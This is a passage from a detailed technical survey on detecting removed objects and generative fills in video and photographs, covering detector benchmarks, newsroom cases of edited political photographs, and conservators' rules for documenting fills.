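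## Experiments on objects removed from video

When someone removes a person from a film, the wall behind that person may be visible a few frames earlier or later, and a removal tool can copy it into the gap. If the person covers the wall for the whole shot, the tool has to generate it, as it would in a photograph. Fills that don't match from frame to frame flicker, so video detectors can check for inconsistencies over time as well as for traces in single frames.

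### Copying the background or inventing it

Propagation methods, such as ProPainter and E2FGVI, estimate how each part of the picture moves between frames, extend that motion into the hole left by the removed object and copy pixels along it. A network then cleans up the result. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Draft to Draft-Free*, note that these methods leave blurred or distorted structures, especially in large holes. Diffusion models make more realistic texture, but they can fill the hole with a plausible background that differs from the real one.

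Some newer tools both copy background and invent it. DiffuEraser refines ProPainter's fill with a diffusion model. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a model to turn ProPainter's rough drafts into finished video in 50 steps, then trained a second to do the same in one step and a third to work without a draft. The third model denoises a video in about one second and is more than 40 times faster than ROSE, another diffusion-based remover. A fill from a combined tool can contain both copied and invented background, and a label that names the tool doesn't show which parts were invented.

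### Recoverable and unrecoverable pixels

Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal*, separate the two kinds of background within a single hole. They start with a clean version of the clip, which shows what the hole hides. A tracking program follows each hidden point through the other frames of the shot. The pixel is recoverable if at least one other frame shows that point outside its own hole, and unrecoverable if none does. For a recoverable pixel $p$ in frame $j$, the gap is the distance to the nearest frame $k$ that shows it:

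$$g(p) = \min_k |k - j|$$

Suppose a man walks past a poster and covers one corner of it in frame 100. If the corner was last visible in frame 97 and is next visible in frame 112, its gap is 3, the distance to the nearer frame. These gap labels are estimates because the tracker makes mistakes, and only someone with the clean video can calculate them.

Qi and colleagues tested five object-removal tools on 50 clips from DAVIS, a standard collection of short videos. They hid part of each clip, had each tool fill it, restored the original pixels outside the hole and compared the fill with the original footage. The table gives LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, where lower is better. The last column measures flicker as the average change between neighbouring frames after correcting for motion.

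| Remover | Visible within 5 frames | Unrecoverable | Whole hole | Flicker (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter (propagation) | 0.194 | 0.412 | 0.273 | 1.47 |
| E2FGVI-HQ (propagation) | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.231 | 1.77 |
| DiffuEraser (diffusion) | 0.196 | 0.325 | 0.234 | 2.95 |
| MiniMax-Remover (diffusion) | 0.172 | 0.302 | 0.194 | 3.94 |
| ROSE (diffusion) | 0.189 | 0.316 | 0.209 | 5.90 |
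| Original footage | | | | 1.30 |

MiniMax-Remover scores best over the whole hole. It beats E2FGVI-HQ by 0.058 on unrecoverable pixels but is slightly worse on pixels that are visible in another frame within five frames. Averaged clip by clip, its advantage was 0.047 smaller on these recoverable pixels than on unrecoverable ones (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.065). MiniMax-Remover and ROSE showed the same pattern on 80 pairs of real recordings, each pair filmed from a tripod once with the object and once without it.

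The diffusion tools left unused much of the background visible in other frames. When Qi and colleagues replaced each recoverable pixel with the colour from the nearest frame that showed it, the error on those pixels fell by between a quarter and two fifths. They then fed such colours into the diffusion process. Colours tracked on the clean video closed 43% of the gap for MiniMax-Remover and 56% for ROSE. But a real user has only the video with the hole in it, and colours tracked on that video did not help MiniMax-Remover and made ROSE worse. A diffusion remover may therefore generate a piece of wall even though the camera recorded the real one a tenth of a second earlier.

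A checker can compare the same part of the background across video frames, a simple test that a single photograph doesn't allow. If the corner of a poster looks different in frames 97 and 100, and neither light nor focus explains the difference, that is good evidence of a fill. A match is weak evidence that there was no fill, since a propagation tool copies the real corner from another frame. The comparison is useless for unrecoverable pixels, where no frame shows the real background.

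Flicker is another possible trace. The diffusion tools flickered two to four times as much as ProPainter. In unrecoverable areas, ProPainter's flicker score was 0.71, against 1.47 for the original footage, so its fill was smoother over time than the real scene. Both differences can be measured in the laboratory, but Qi and colleagues calculated the motion from the original video, which a checker usually lacks.

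### Changes outside the mask

Removing a person from a video may leave their shadow or reflection behind. According to *EffectErase* (2026), general inpainting tools such as ProPainter fail to erase these effects when they lie outside the mask, and even object removers such as ROSE struggle with them. A tool that erases such a shadow has to change pixels outside the user's mask, so the mask would understate the extent of the edit. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask would bring the shadow back.

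In the real recordings, objects affected the pixels around them. In a ring up to 8 pixels wide around the mask, the squared error between the versions with and without the object was about four times as large as it was farther away. Propagation tools copied these contaminated pixels into the hole. Enlarging the mask by 16 pixels improved ProPainter's fill considerably.

*LoVoRA* (2025) removes or adds objects in video without a mask, like the photo-editing tools that need only an instruction, so there is no user selection for a provenance label to record.

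### Detectors from 2021 to 2024

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Video Inpainting Detection*, present VIDNet, which they believe was the first learned detector for filled video. It receives each frame together with a compression-error map. To make the map, the program saves the frame again as a JPEG at quality 50 and takes the difference:

$$I_{\text{ELA}} = |I - I_{\text{jpg}}|$$

Here $I$ is the frame and $I_{\text{jpg}}$ is the saved copy. Areas with different compression histories can change by different amounts. Sharp edges also show up in the map, so VIDNet uses the map alongside the frame. A recurrent network, which carries memory from one frame to the next, then predicts the mask.

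Zhou and colleagues used 30 DAVIS videos for training and 20 for testing, and removed objects from each with three methods from 2019. They trained VIDNet on two methods at a time and tested it on all three. For one pair of training methods, VIDNet's memory across frames raised F1 by only about 0.02 over a version that judged each frame alone. The compression map raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.71 for one removal method but hardly changed it for the other two.

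Later detectors were tested on the same three removal methods, so their scores show the field's progress. Each figure below is the F1 score on a removal method left out of the detector's training data.

| Detector | Copy-and-paste networks | Deep Video Inpainting | Onion-peel networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDNet (2021) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| TruVIL (2024) | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| ViLocal (2024) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
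| UVL2 (2023, revised 2024) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Some of the improvement comes from more data, since TruVIL and ViLocal each had 830 training videos and VIDNet had 30. VIDNet's F1 was also only 0.37 on a different set of 100 videos filled by a fourth method.

*Trusted Video Inpainting Localization via Deep Attentive Noise Learning* (Lou, Cao and Lin, 2024) presents TruVIL, which looks for irregular noise. It applies high-pass filters, as HP-FCN does, to the frames and again in the network's early layers. The network reads five consecutive frames and outputs a mask of the inpainted area in the middle one. On six inpainting methods it had not been trained on, mostly newer than those in its training data, its F1 averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. TruFor, one of the better localizers for still images, averaged 0.33 on the same videos.

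In *Video Inpainting Localization with Contrastive Learning*, the same group (Lou, Cao and Lin, 2024) argues that different removal tools leave different traces, so a detector trained to treat all fills as alike will learn the traces of only a few tools. They instead trained ViLocal to give similar outputs to pixels of the same kind within one video, and different outputs to filled and untouched pixels. This helped on the three methods from 2019. On three later ones, ViLocal did worse than TruVIL, scoring 0.53 against 0.70 on fills by E2FGVI and 0.52 against 0.72 on fills by STTN.

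*UVL2* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2023) combines noise with texture, edges and frequency patterns. It includes noise because each recording device and each generator distributes noise differently. All four detectors dealt with removal tools that predate the diffusion-based ones, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Losses from video compression

Most video online has been compressed for storage by a program called a codec. H.264 is the most common, and its quality setting, CRF, runs from 0 (lossless) to 51 (lowest quality), with 23 as the default. To prepare TruVIL for compressed video, Lou and colleagues compressed a quarter of its training videos at CRF 23. On fills by E2FGVI, TruVIL's F1 fell from 0.70 without compression to 0.67 at CRF 23 and 0.61 at CRF 28. They ran TruFor as released, and its F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.03 at CRF 23.

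A clip that someone edits, uploads and downloads has usually been compressed more than once. Lou and colleagues compressed filled videos twice with every pairing of four codecs, and ViLocal's F1 was between 0.22 and 0.49. All the scores below 0.40 involved the old MPEG-4 codec.

After two passes through FFV1, a format that many film archives use, F1 was 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 after two passes of H.264. This is odd because FFV1 is lossless, and lossless storage can't remove traces of editing. A colour conversion before encoding may have removed them, or these videos may have been hard to begin with, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from compression.

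### Tests on newer removers

*VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the newest localizer, uses a large video network that can predict a hidden part of a clip from the rest of it. It hides every small block of the video over two complementary passes and compares each prediction with the block's actual content and with the neighbouring moment, before or after. Untouched video also produces prediction errors, so instead of simply flagging the largest ones, VICA uses a small added network that learns which patterns of error go with a fill.

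Lin and colleagues tested the detector on AINPAINT, a 2026 collection with eight editing methods. The detector had been trained on two of these methods, and they retrained the older detectors on the same two.

| Detector | F1 on AINPAINT | F1 on MOSE100 | Untouched blocks wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLocal | 0.21 | 0.31 | 5.0% |
| TruVIL | 0.24 | 0.50 | 6.9% |
| RelayFormer | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.3% |
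| The detector published with AINPAINT | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.1% |
| VICA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.4% |

MOSE100 is the set of crowded scenes that Lou and colleagues built, with fills by older tools. These F1 scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Lin and colleagues score blocks rather than pixels. On AINPAINT, a block covers 18 by 10 pixels in two consecutive frames and counts as filled if at least one of its pixels is filled. The low scores for ViLocal and TruVIL may also be partly due to retraining on a smaller set of clips, so newer fills may not be the only cause.

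VICA's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75 after compression with either H.264 or the newer HEVC codec at CRF 23. It remained the best of the five, and its outline would still be useful for checking a label that gives the location of an edit.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% means an average of about 18 wrongly marked blocks among the 4,608 in each 16-frame window. The average doesn't show whether these errors are concentrated in a few videos, in which case most untouched videos would come out clean. The false marks also fall mainly on featureless areas such as sky and water, which are often the kind of background a removal leaves behind.

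The average over eight methods also hides large differences between them. Adding entirely generated videos to the filled ones used to train VICA raised its IoU by 16 points on CoCoCo, a text-guided diffusion model, but lowered it by 12 points on LDVI, another method.

In *FakeParts*, Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) tested whole-video and whole-frame detectors on 2,000 object removals by DiffuEraser and 2,000 by ProPainter. For each detector, they report the average "fake" score, not the share of fills it caught. For people, they report the share of clips called fake, based on 80 participants who judged 20 clips each.

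| Judge | Real videos | Videos with an object removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| UnivFD | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| NPR | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| FatFormer | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| DeMamba | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| AIGVDet | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CNNDetection | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In their discussion, Brison and colleagues give higher inpainting figures for FatFormer and C2P-CLIP, but those match the table's row for frame interpolation. DeMamba and AIGVDet, the two detectors that analyse motion, rated the edited videos as more genuine than the real ones. One possible reason, unrelated to the fill, is that the edited clips ran at 6 frames per second and the real ones at 28. This difference could also have affected the human participants.

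Few researchers have tested detectors on diffusion-based removers, and possibly none on ROSE or MiniMax-Remover. *BeyondMasks* (2026) compares these two with seven other recent removal and editing tools, and the tests above cover at least three of the nine (ProPainter, DiffuEraser and CoCoCo). ROSE and MiniMax-Remover pass the clip through an autoencoder, so their output may be fully regenerated unless someone restores the original pixels, as Qi and colleagues did. No one appears to have measured, for these two tools, whether full regeneration defeats video localizers as it does most photo localizers, or whether flicker reveals the fill.

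### Scanned film

The detectors above were trained on digital video. With film, a camera exposes the film chemically, a laboratory may copy it several times, and a scanner then photographs it frame by frame. None of the detector tests above measured performance on film scans, so the following points are inferences from how each trace arises, not test results.

Film grain makes copied pixels easier to find. Each frame has its own random grain, so an exact match between two frames is strong evidence of copying, as is an exact match of noise within an uncompressed photograph. In compressed digital video, repeated noise is weak evidence of editing, because codecs copy blocks between frames to save space. Grain can also repeat on film without tampering. If a laboratory printed one frame several times to slow the action, the negative's grain repeats, although each print frame adds its own. In a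 generative fill, the grain may be missing or too even unless a restorer has added artificial grain.

The sensor test assumes a digital camera. Film has no sensor, but the scanner does, and its pattern should be present in every frame of the scan. The test would then detect fills made after scanning. It would miss a fill that someone made earlier and recorded back onto film, because the second scan would put the scanner's pattern over the fill too.

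Film also provides more pixels. A block of 32 by 32 pixels was too small for the test in a single photograph, but 16 frames of that block contain as many pixels as one block of 128 by 128. If the noise varies independently from frame to frame, as grain does, the test could pool the frames and reach the same error rates as on the larger block. Grain also adds noise, and if that halved the correlation, the test would need 64 frames, or under three seconds of film.

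Two common scanning steps could spoil this test. Correcting for uneven pixels removes part of the scanner's pattern, and stabilising the picture afterwards moves the pattern out of line. The test can also miss copying if the film camera did not move, because the tool then takes the wall from the same position in another frame, where the scanner's pattern is the same. Digital video from a fixed camera has the same weakness. On film, the repeated grain could still reveal the copy.

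Other traces transfer badly:

- **Demosaicing.** Some scanners photograph each frame separately in red, green and blue, so there is no demosaicing and no pattern for a fill to interrupt.
- **Compression history.** Archives often store the master scan without loss. VIDNet's compression map then has little to compare, unless somebody made the fill on a compressed copy. A viewing copy in H.264 brings back the losses described above.
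- **Consistency over time.** Old film shifts slightly in the scanner's gate and varies in brightness from frame to frame. A detector that compares neighbouring frames could mistake this for a fill.
- **Physical splices.** In film, a splice is a join between two strips. Frames may be missing there, and the grain may change abruptly, so a join can look like tampering. If a repair cuts a shot short, fewer frames are left to show the background behind an object, and more of any hole becomes unrecoverable.

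Software that removes dust and scratches from film usually fills them from neighbouring frames, so a restored film can contain thousands of small fills that were not meant to deceive. Even a perfect detector would mark them all. To tell a repaired scratch from a removed person, a checker would need the size and position of each fill or the restorer's record of the work.

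## Detectors and edited photographs outside the laboratory

Journalists checking a news photograph can often use evidence that benchmarks leave out, such as earlier copies of the picture, other photographers' shots of the same moment, and accounts from people who were there. In four prominent cases between 2024 and 2026, such evidence or a visible mistake exposed the edit, and detectors contributed little. Most photographs lack such evidence, so a public detector may be all a checker has.

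### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace issued a picture of the Princess of Wales with her three children, her first official photograph since abdominal surgery in January. By early evening the Associated Press (AP), Getty, Reuters and AFP had decided to withdraw it. Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up with the sleeve of her sweater (Melley, 2024, *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo*). AP told its clients to delete the picture because the source appeared to have manipulated it. The next day the princess wrote on X that she occasionally experimented with editing, and apologised for the confusion (SBS, *Kate Middleton apologises for 'any confusion' caused by editing of family photo*).

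A visible error raised the suspicion and an admission confirmed it, but outsiders still don't know how much she changed. Royal sources spoke of "minor adjustments", and Press Gazette reports that the palace would not release the unedited picture. The error shows only where the editing went wrong, and a picture editor could not see a well-made change elsewhere in the frame. Outsiders also can't tell from the sleeve which software she used, since careless manual compositing can cause the same error as easily as generative fill.

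Kindelan (2024) reports in *Kate Middleton photo fallout* that AFP stopped regarding the palace as a trusted source after the photo. Accepting a provenance label because of who signed it requires the same kind of trust.

### The White House arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. According to the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026), Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest at 10:21 a.m., and the White House posted another version at 10:54. Levy Armstrong looks calm in Noem's version but is sobbing in the White House's, and Blavity notes that her skin is also darker there. An AFP report carried by Black Belt News Network says that the White House post had no notice of editing, and that nobody could say at first whether the editor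 had used AI or other software.

The earlier copy showed within hours that the photo had been altered. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search engines to trace the calm version to Noem's posts and the crying one to the White House account. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not cried, and the Associated Press (2026) reported the next day that Levy Armstrong had released her own video of the arrest. The White House did not deny the change, and a spokesman replied that "the memes will continue".

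However, someone had already edited the earlier copy to blur the face of the agent beside her. Comparing the two posts therefore showed what changed between 10:21 and 10:54, but not what else someone might have changed before that.

Reporters also tried to find out which tool had made the edit. Google's AI products hide a watermark called SynthID in the pictures they make or edit, and the public can ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check for it. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three attempts. In the first, reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that the first two carried Google's markers and that the third seemed to be the original.

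The Intercept published that result. Google could not reproduce it a few hours later, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the picture of the woman crying authentic, and described her as stoic. Less than an hour later, a third check found no Google watermark. Google never explained the difference, and without access to the detector, nobody outside the company could tell whether the first check was a false positive or the third had missed a watermark.

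Six months later, Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories found a fault in the same service (Schenk 2026, *Warning*). In each of four chats, he uploaded a real or an AI-generated file and asked about SynthID, then did the same with a file of the opposite kind. Gemini repeated its first answer each time. Google told him on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem. This fault doesn't fit The Intercept's first result, because there Gemini gave different answers about files in a single chat. In both episodes, though, the user saw only a chatbot's account of what the detector had found, and that account could be wrong even if the detector was right.

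Even a correct negative from Gemini's check would not have ruled out an edit made with another company's model, because the check recognises only watermarks from Google's tools.

### Two edits from September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Donald Trump posted a picture of himself welcoming the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to Washington. News photographers had caught Trump grimacing as a bomber flew overhead, but in the posted picture his face is stoic, according to ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that both first ladies also seem to have disappeared, leaving only the aide Natalie Harp in the background. In Denmark, Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, compared the post with a photograph by AFP's Brendan Smialowski and found several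 mismatched details. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* and *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), by the fact-checkers of the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, both concluded that the picture was edited with AI.

This comparison is weaker than the one in January. An agency photographer shoots from a different place and at a different instant, so a different expression proves little by itself. Missing people are better evidence if other pictures show them in view at that moment. But nobody can subtract one photographer's picture from another's, so even strong evidence of this kind shows only which content is false, not which pixels the software changed.

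Two weeks earlier, a much smaller edit had added a microphone's shadow to the upper lip of Alice Weidel, the leader of Germany's far-right AfD party, so that it looked like a moustache. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found the original 2016 photograph, which shows the microphone but no shadow on her face. Whole-image detectors do worst on small edits like this one, as Pandolfini and colleagues found. The original showed at once that the image had been edited, but it was available only because it had been public for ten years. If the editor had started from an unpublished photograph, fact-checkers would have had no original to find.

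### Newsroom tests of public detectors

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 scans by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools did better on real pictures than on fakes. Most judged the White House's altered arrest photograph to be real, and most missed the alterations in the newspaper's own test pictures. The article gives no counts for these edited pictures, so it supports the view that public detectors usually miss such edits but doesn't establish how often.

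Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. They started with 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two edited versions of each. They asked for better lighting and a blurred background in the light edit, and for a change of meaning, such as a missile striking a ship, in the heavy edit. They gave all 45 images to each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as a flag.

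| Detector | Real photographs flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Hive's heavy edits the audit gives both "nine" and 73%, which would be 11.)

Together the tools flagged 10 of 75 real photographs, or 13%. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but this is weak evidence that their false alarm rates are low, because a detector that wrongly flags 18% of real photographs would still pass 15 in a row about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that a false alarm rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 real photographs without a single flag.

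War photographs may also be unusually hard for detectors to judge. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and odd lighting can all cause false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often combine several of them.

ScamAI, ZeroGPT and AI or Not flagged nearly all the heavy edits, but also 12 to 14 of the light ones. The same chatbots made both kinds of edit and may well have redrawn the whole frame each time. If so, these tools were probably responding to the redrawing, as Corvi2023 did in the laboratory, and not to any change in what the pictures show.

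Hive and Sightengine failed to flag most of the light edits, and Sightengine also missed ten of the 15 heavy ones. In the laboratory, Nebioglu and colleagues found that these two services caught 83% and 86% of regenerated fills, with false alarm rates of about 1% or less. The models in that study were several years older than the chatbots in the audit, which may explain part of the gap. The detector versions may also matter, because NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool, and Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said his company has more advanced models for lighter edits.

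The tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures. A careful user can't tell which tool to believe, and someone who wants to dismiss a real photograph has a good chance of finding a detector that flags it.

### Free tools in the hands of investigators

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of free tool. Forensic tools such as Forensically produce maps of noise, compression differences and duplicated areas that a person has to interpret. AI classifiers return a verdict and a score. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience tried three forensic tools on 100 images and three classifiers on another 150.

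| Tool | Kind | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 83% | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 84% | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 87% | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 70% | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 52% | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 48% | 4 of 60 (7%) |

The forensic tools caught most fakes because they made almost every image look suspicious. In one genuine photograph, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background set off several of InVID's tests in the same place. Forensically marked repeated architectural textures as copies, a false alarm that also affected the duplicate searches of the 2000s. But the "real" group included photographs with ordinary edits, so some of these flags may have correctly detected edits that the researchers did not count as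 forgery.

Only the forensic tools were tested on locally altered photographs, and on just 19 of them. Investigators caught 15 or 16 of the 19 with each tool, but could rarely tell how the forger had altered the photograph. The paper's breakdown by type also lists 72 forgeries, although the set contained 63 fakes. Part of the set came from CASIA-v2, a 2013 collection whose forgeries predate generative fill, so the detection rate of about 80% is weak evidence of how well the tools work on current edits.

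Before the 150 images were run through the classifiers, an investigator examined them using only zoom and judged 94% correctly. Ordinary viewers in laboratory studies of fills did far worse, recognising roughly half of the edited pictures. The investigator's experience probably helped, but so did the material, which consisted of wholly generated pictures and swapped faces, many from older models. These contained visible mistakes, such as mismatched eyes or weapons with missing parts, that may not appear when a model fills one corner of a real photograph.

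### Processing inside the phone

All these tests rely on some photographs being untouched, but phone cameras make "untouched" hard to define. A guide to detection tools from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) lists four iPhone features that apply AI as the phone takes the picture: Portrait Mode, Smart HDR, Deep Fusion and Night mode. Portrait Mode blurs the background, and the others combine several exposures into one picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro goes further, using a diffusion model at its highest zoom settings to add plausible fine detail that the camera did not record.

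A phone photograph can contain pixels generated by a model even if nobody edited it and the people and buildings in it were really there. Because the camera's file is the original, a newsroom that compares it with a published copy will see every later edit but none of the phone's own processing.

News agencies' rules face the same difficulty. AP accepts cropping and modest colour correction but forbids digitally blurred backgrounds and even the removal of red eye. A photographer who blurs a background in Photoshop breaks the rule, and a phone in Portrait Mode produces much the same picture before anyone has decided to edit it.

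Detectors can wrongly flag real footage as AI-generated. During the Iran war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours of his death. Users ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% "likely to be AI-generated", and offered the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that other images of the café confirmed the video was real, and that a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly. Dennis Ng, ScamAI's co-founder, told them that his company's model classes even a real image as manipulated if it finds an AI filter. By that definition, the model could flag a photo because of the phone's own processing and be technically correct.

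The sensor test may also be less reliable on phones that combine exposures or generate detail. The phone has to shift hand-held exposures into line to combine them, which moves the sensor's pattern out of place, and any generated detail lacks the pattern altogether. Blocks of an unedited picture could therefore fail the test. This is an inference from how the test works, since none of the sensor-test experiments described above used such a phone.

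### Flags among 100,000 photographs

The reliability of a flag or a clean result depends on how common fills are in the pictures being checked. Suppose an agency uses Corvi2023 to scan 100,000 unlabelled photographs, 2,000 of which contain a fill. Nebioglu and colleagues found that this detector caught 89% of regenerated fills and 11.4% of spliced ones, and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real photographs. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 490 of the 98,000 photographs without a fill.

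| | If all the fills are regenerated | If all the fills are spliced |
|---|---|---|
| Fills caught | 1,780 | 228 |
| Fills missed | 220 | 1,772 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 32% |
| Chance of a fill after a clean result | 0.2% | 1.8% |

For spliced fills, a clean result lowers the chance that a photograph contains a fill from 2% to 1.8%, so it doesn't justify calling an unlabelled photograph unfilled. The results in the regenerated column look much better, but the agency doesn't know which kind of output it has. If half the fills were spliced and half regenerated, a clean result would leave a chance of about 1%.

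These figures use a false alarm rate from the laboratory. If that rate rose to 8% on pictures from the internet, about the rate at which FaceOnLive and Bitmind flagged real images, there would be 7,840 false alarms. Only 19% of flags would then be correct for regenerated fills, and 3% for spliced ones. The agency would spend most of its time clearing genuine photographs.

A detector's flags are usually more reliable for a fact-checker, because she looks at pictures that already seem doubtful. If 30% of those pictures contain a spliced fill, roughly nine in ten flags would be right at the laboratory rates, but a picture that wasn't flagged would still have a 28% chance of containing one.

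A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that both depend on the background having been redrawn will miss the same splices, so a clean result from both adds very little to a clean result from one.

### Detector results in newsrooms and courts

In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), Emmanuelle Saliba, a former television journalist who now works for the detection company GetReal, describes the company's software as one "layer of confirmation" among several. The New York Times similarly advised readers to back up any detector's verdict with official photographs or news reports. According to Poynter, the newspaper found the detectors of little help in January 2026, when Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs.

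Rettinger and colleagues recommend that investigators screen pictures with AI classifiers and then examine the flagged ones with forensic tools. The classifier FaceOnLive caught 70% of the fakes, and the forensic tool Forensically caught 83% of those in its set. If the two tools make independent mistakes, both would flag only about 58% of fakes, and false alarms would fall from 8% to about 2.5%. The procedure is a reasonable way to confirm a suspicion, but it can't show that a picture is genuine, because a fake that the first tool misses never reaches the second.

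A court needs the reasons for a detector's result as well as the result itself. An investigator can show a judge a forensic map and explain it, but the tools that produce these maps wrongly flagged between 30% and 62% of real images. Classifiers wrongly flagged fewer real images, but they give no reasons for their scores, which were often high even when the result was wrong. Wrongly flagging a real image matters especially in a criminal case, because it can lead a court to disregard genuine evidence.

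Two defence lawyers told The Intercept how the White House picture might affect Levy Armstrong's prosecution. Jeffrey Lichtman thought it could prejudice people against her and said he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby did not expect a judge to dismiss the case or impose a serious sanction. Neither lawyer needed a detector to make his argument, because the earlier photograph was public and the White House had not denied the change.

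When an investigator relies on detection software, Rettinger and colleagues ask for a report that lists each tool and its known limitations and explains how human judgement contributed to the conclusion. They also advise treating each result as valid only for the date of the test, because companies update their models and the same file may get a different score a month later.

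## How conservators record what they filled

Fact-checkers exposed the White House arrest photograph because an earlier copy happened to be public. Conservators try not to depend on such luck. Their professional rules call for them to record an object's condition before treating it, write down what they add, and use additions that others can find and remove. American conservators have had written standards since 1963, so their experience shows how records of fills work over decades when the people keeping them mostly want them to be accurate.

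### The rules for filling a loss

Conservators call the filling of a missing area "compensation for loss". Under Guideline 23 of the American Institute for Conservation's 1994 *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice*, the conservator should document the fill, and other people should be able to detect it by "common examination methods". The fill should also be reversible and should not misrepresent the object, especially by covering or removing original material.

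A conservator's report and a detectable fill partly make up for each other's failures. If the report is lost, an examiner can still find the fill, and if she overlooks the fill, she can use the report to locate it. A provenance label on a generative fill often lacks this backup, because the tool is meant to produce a fill that nobody can pick out.

Under other guidelines, the conservator first examines the object and writes a dated, named report on its materials and condition, then a treatment plan with the reasons for the work and its risks. During treatment, they keep dated notes on the techniques, the composition of the materials and "the nature and extent of all alterations". They give the owner a copy and advise keeping it with the object, but the two are not physically attached. The conservator should also preserve the records, so that a scholar who suspects the owner's copy is incomplete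 may have another to compare it with.

Outsiders may never see either copy, because the code treats the relationship with the owner as confidential and requires a conservator to get written permission to publish information from a treatment. The code also lets the amount of documentation vary with the circumstances, but the American Institute for Conservation's companion *Commentaries to the Guidelines for Practice* limits that freedom by defining accepted practice for each guideline. According to the institute's history of its rules, the commentaries on documentation came first, in 1996, and the institute revised two of them in 2008 to cover digital records.

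The American Institute for Conservation's proposed revision of its *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice* (2025) would loosen the rule on detectability. Changes should be identifiable "when possible", and documentation may supplement or complement detectability. The draft's section on intervention doesn't mention reversibility, but the draft asks conservators to record the location of alterations as well as their extent, and to disclose any AI they use to produce or interpret the documentation. The institute still had the 1994 text on its website in August 2026. If it adopts the draft, conservators could rely more on the record and less on detectable fills, which would make their position more like that of someone checking a provenance label.

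### Retouching that shows up close

Cesare Brandi, an Italian art historian and the first director of the state restoration institute in Rome, developed much of the theory behind detectable fills. In *Teoria del restauro* (1963), he argued that a restorer should recover the unity of a picture as far as possible without forging it or erasing the traces of its history. These aims conflict wherever paint is missing, because an undetectable repair would restore the picture's unity but deceive the viewer.

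Brandi's solution was tratteggio, which fills the gap with fine parallel lines. Their colours blend at normal viewing distance, but anyone who steps closer can see that they are not the painter's brushwork.

If the lines in a fill are 0.5 mm wide and alternate between two colours, a person with normal eyesight can tell them apart from up to about 1.7 metres away. A photograph of a panel 50 cm wide needs at least 1,000 pixels across to show the same lines, so in a web picture 600 pixels wide they merge and the fill looks original. Viewers can still see the repair on the panel itself, but most scholars and nearly all members of the public see a given painting mainly in reproduction.

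Reversible retouching is much older than Brandi's theory. Piper's *Retouching and the Balance Between Preservation and Authenticity* describes how the painter Carlo Maratta retouched Raphael's Vatican frescoes more than three centuries ago. Maratta used pastels bound in gum arabic so that a later restorer could remove them.

### A treatment from start to finish

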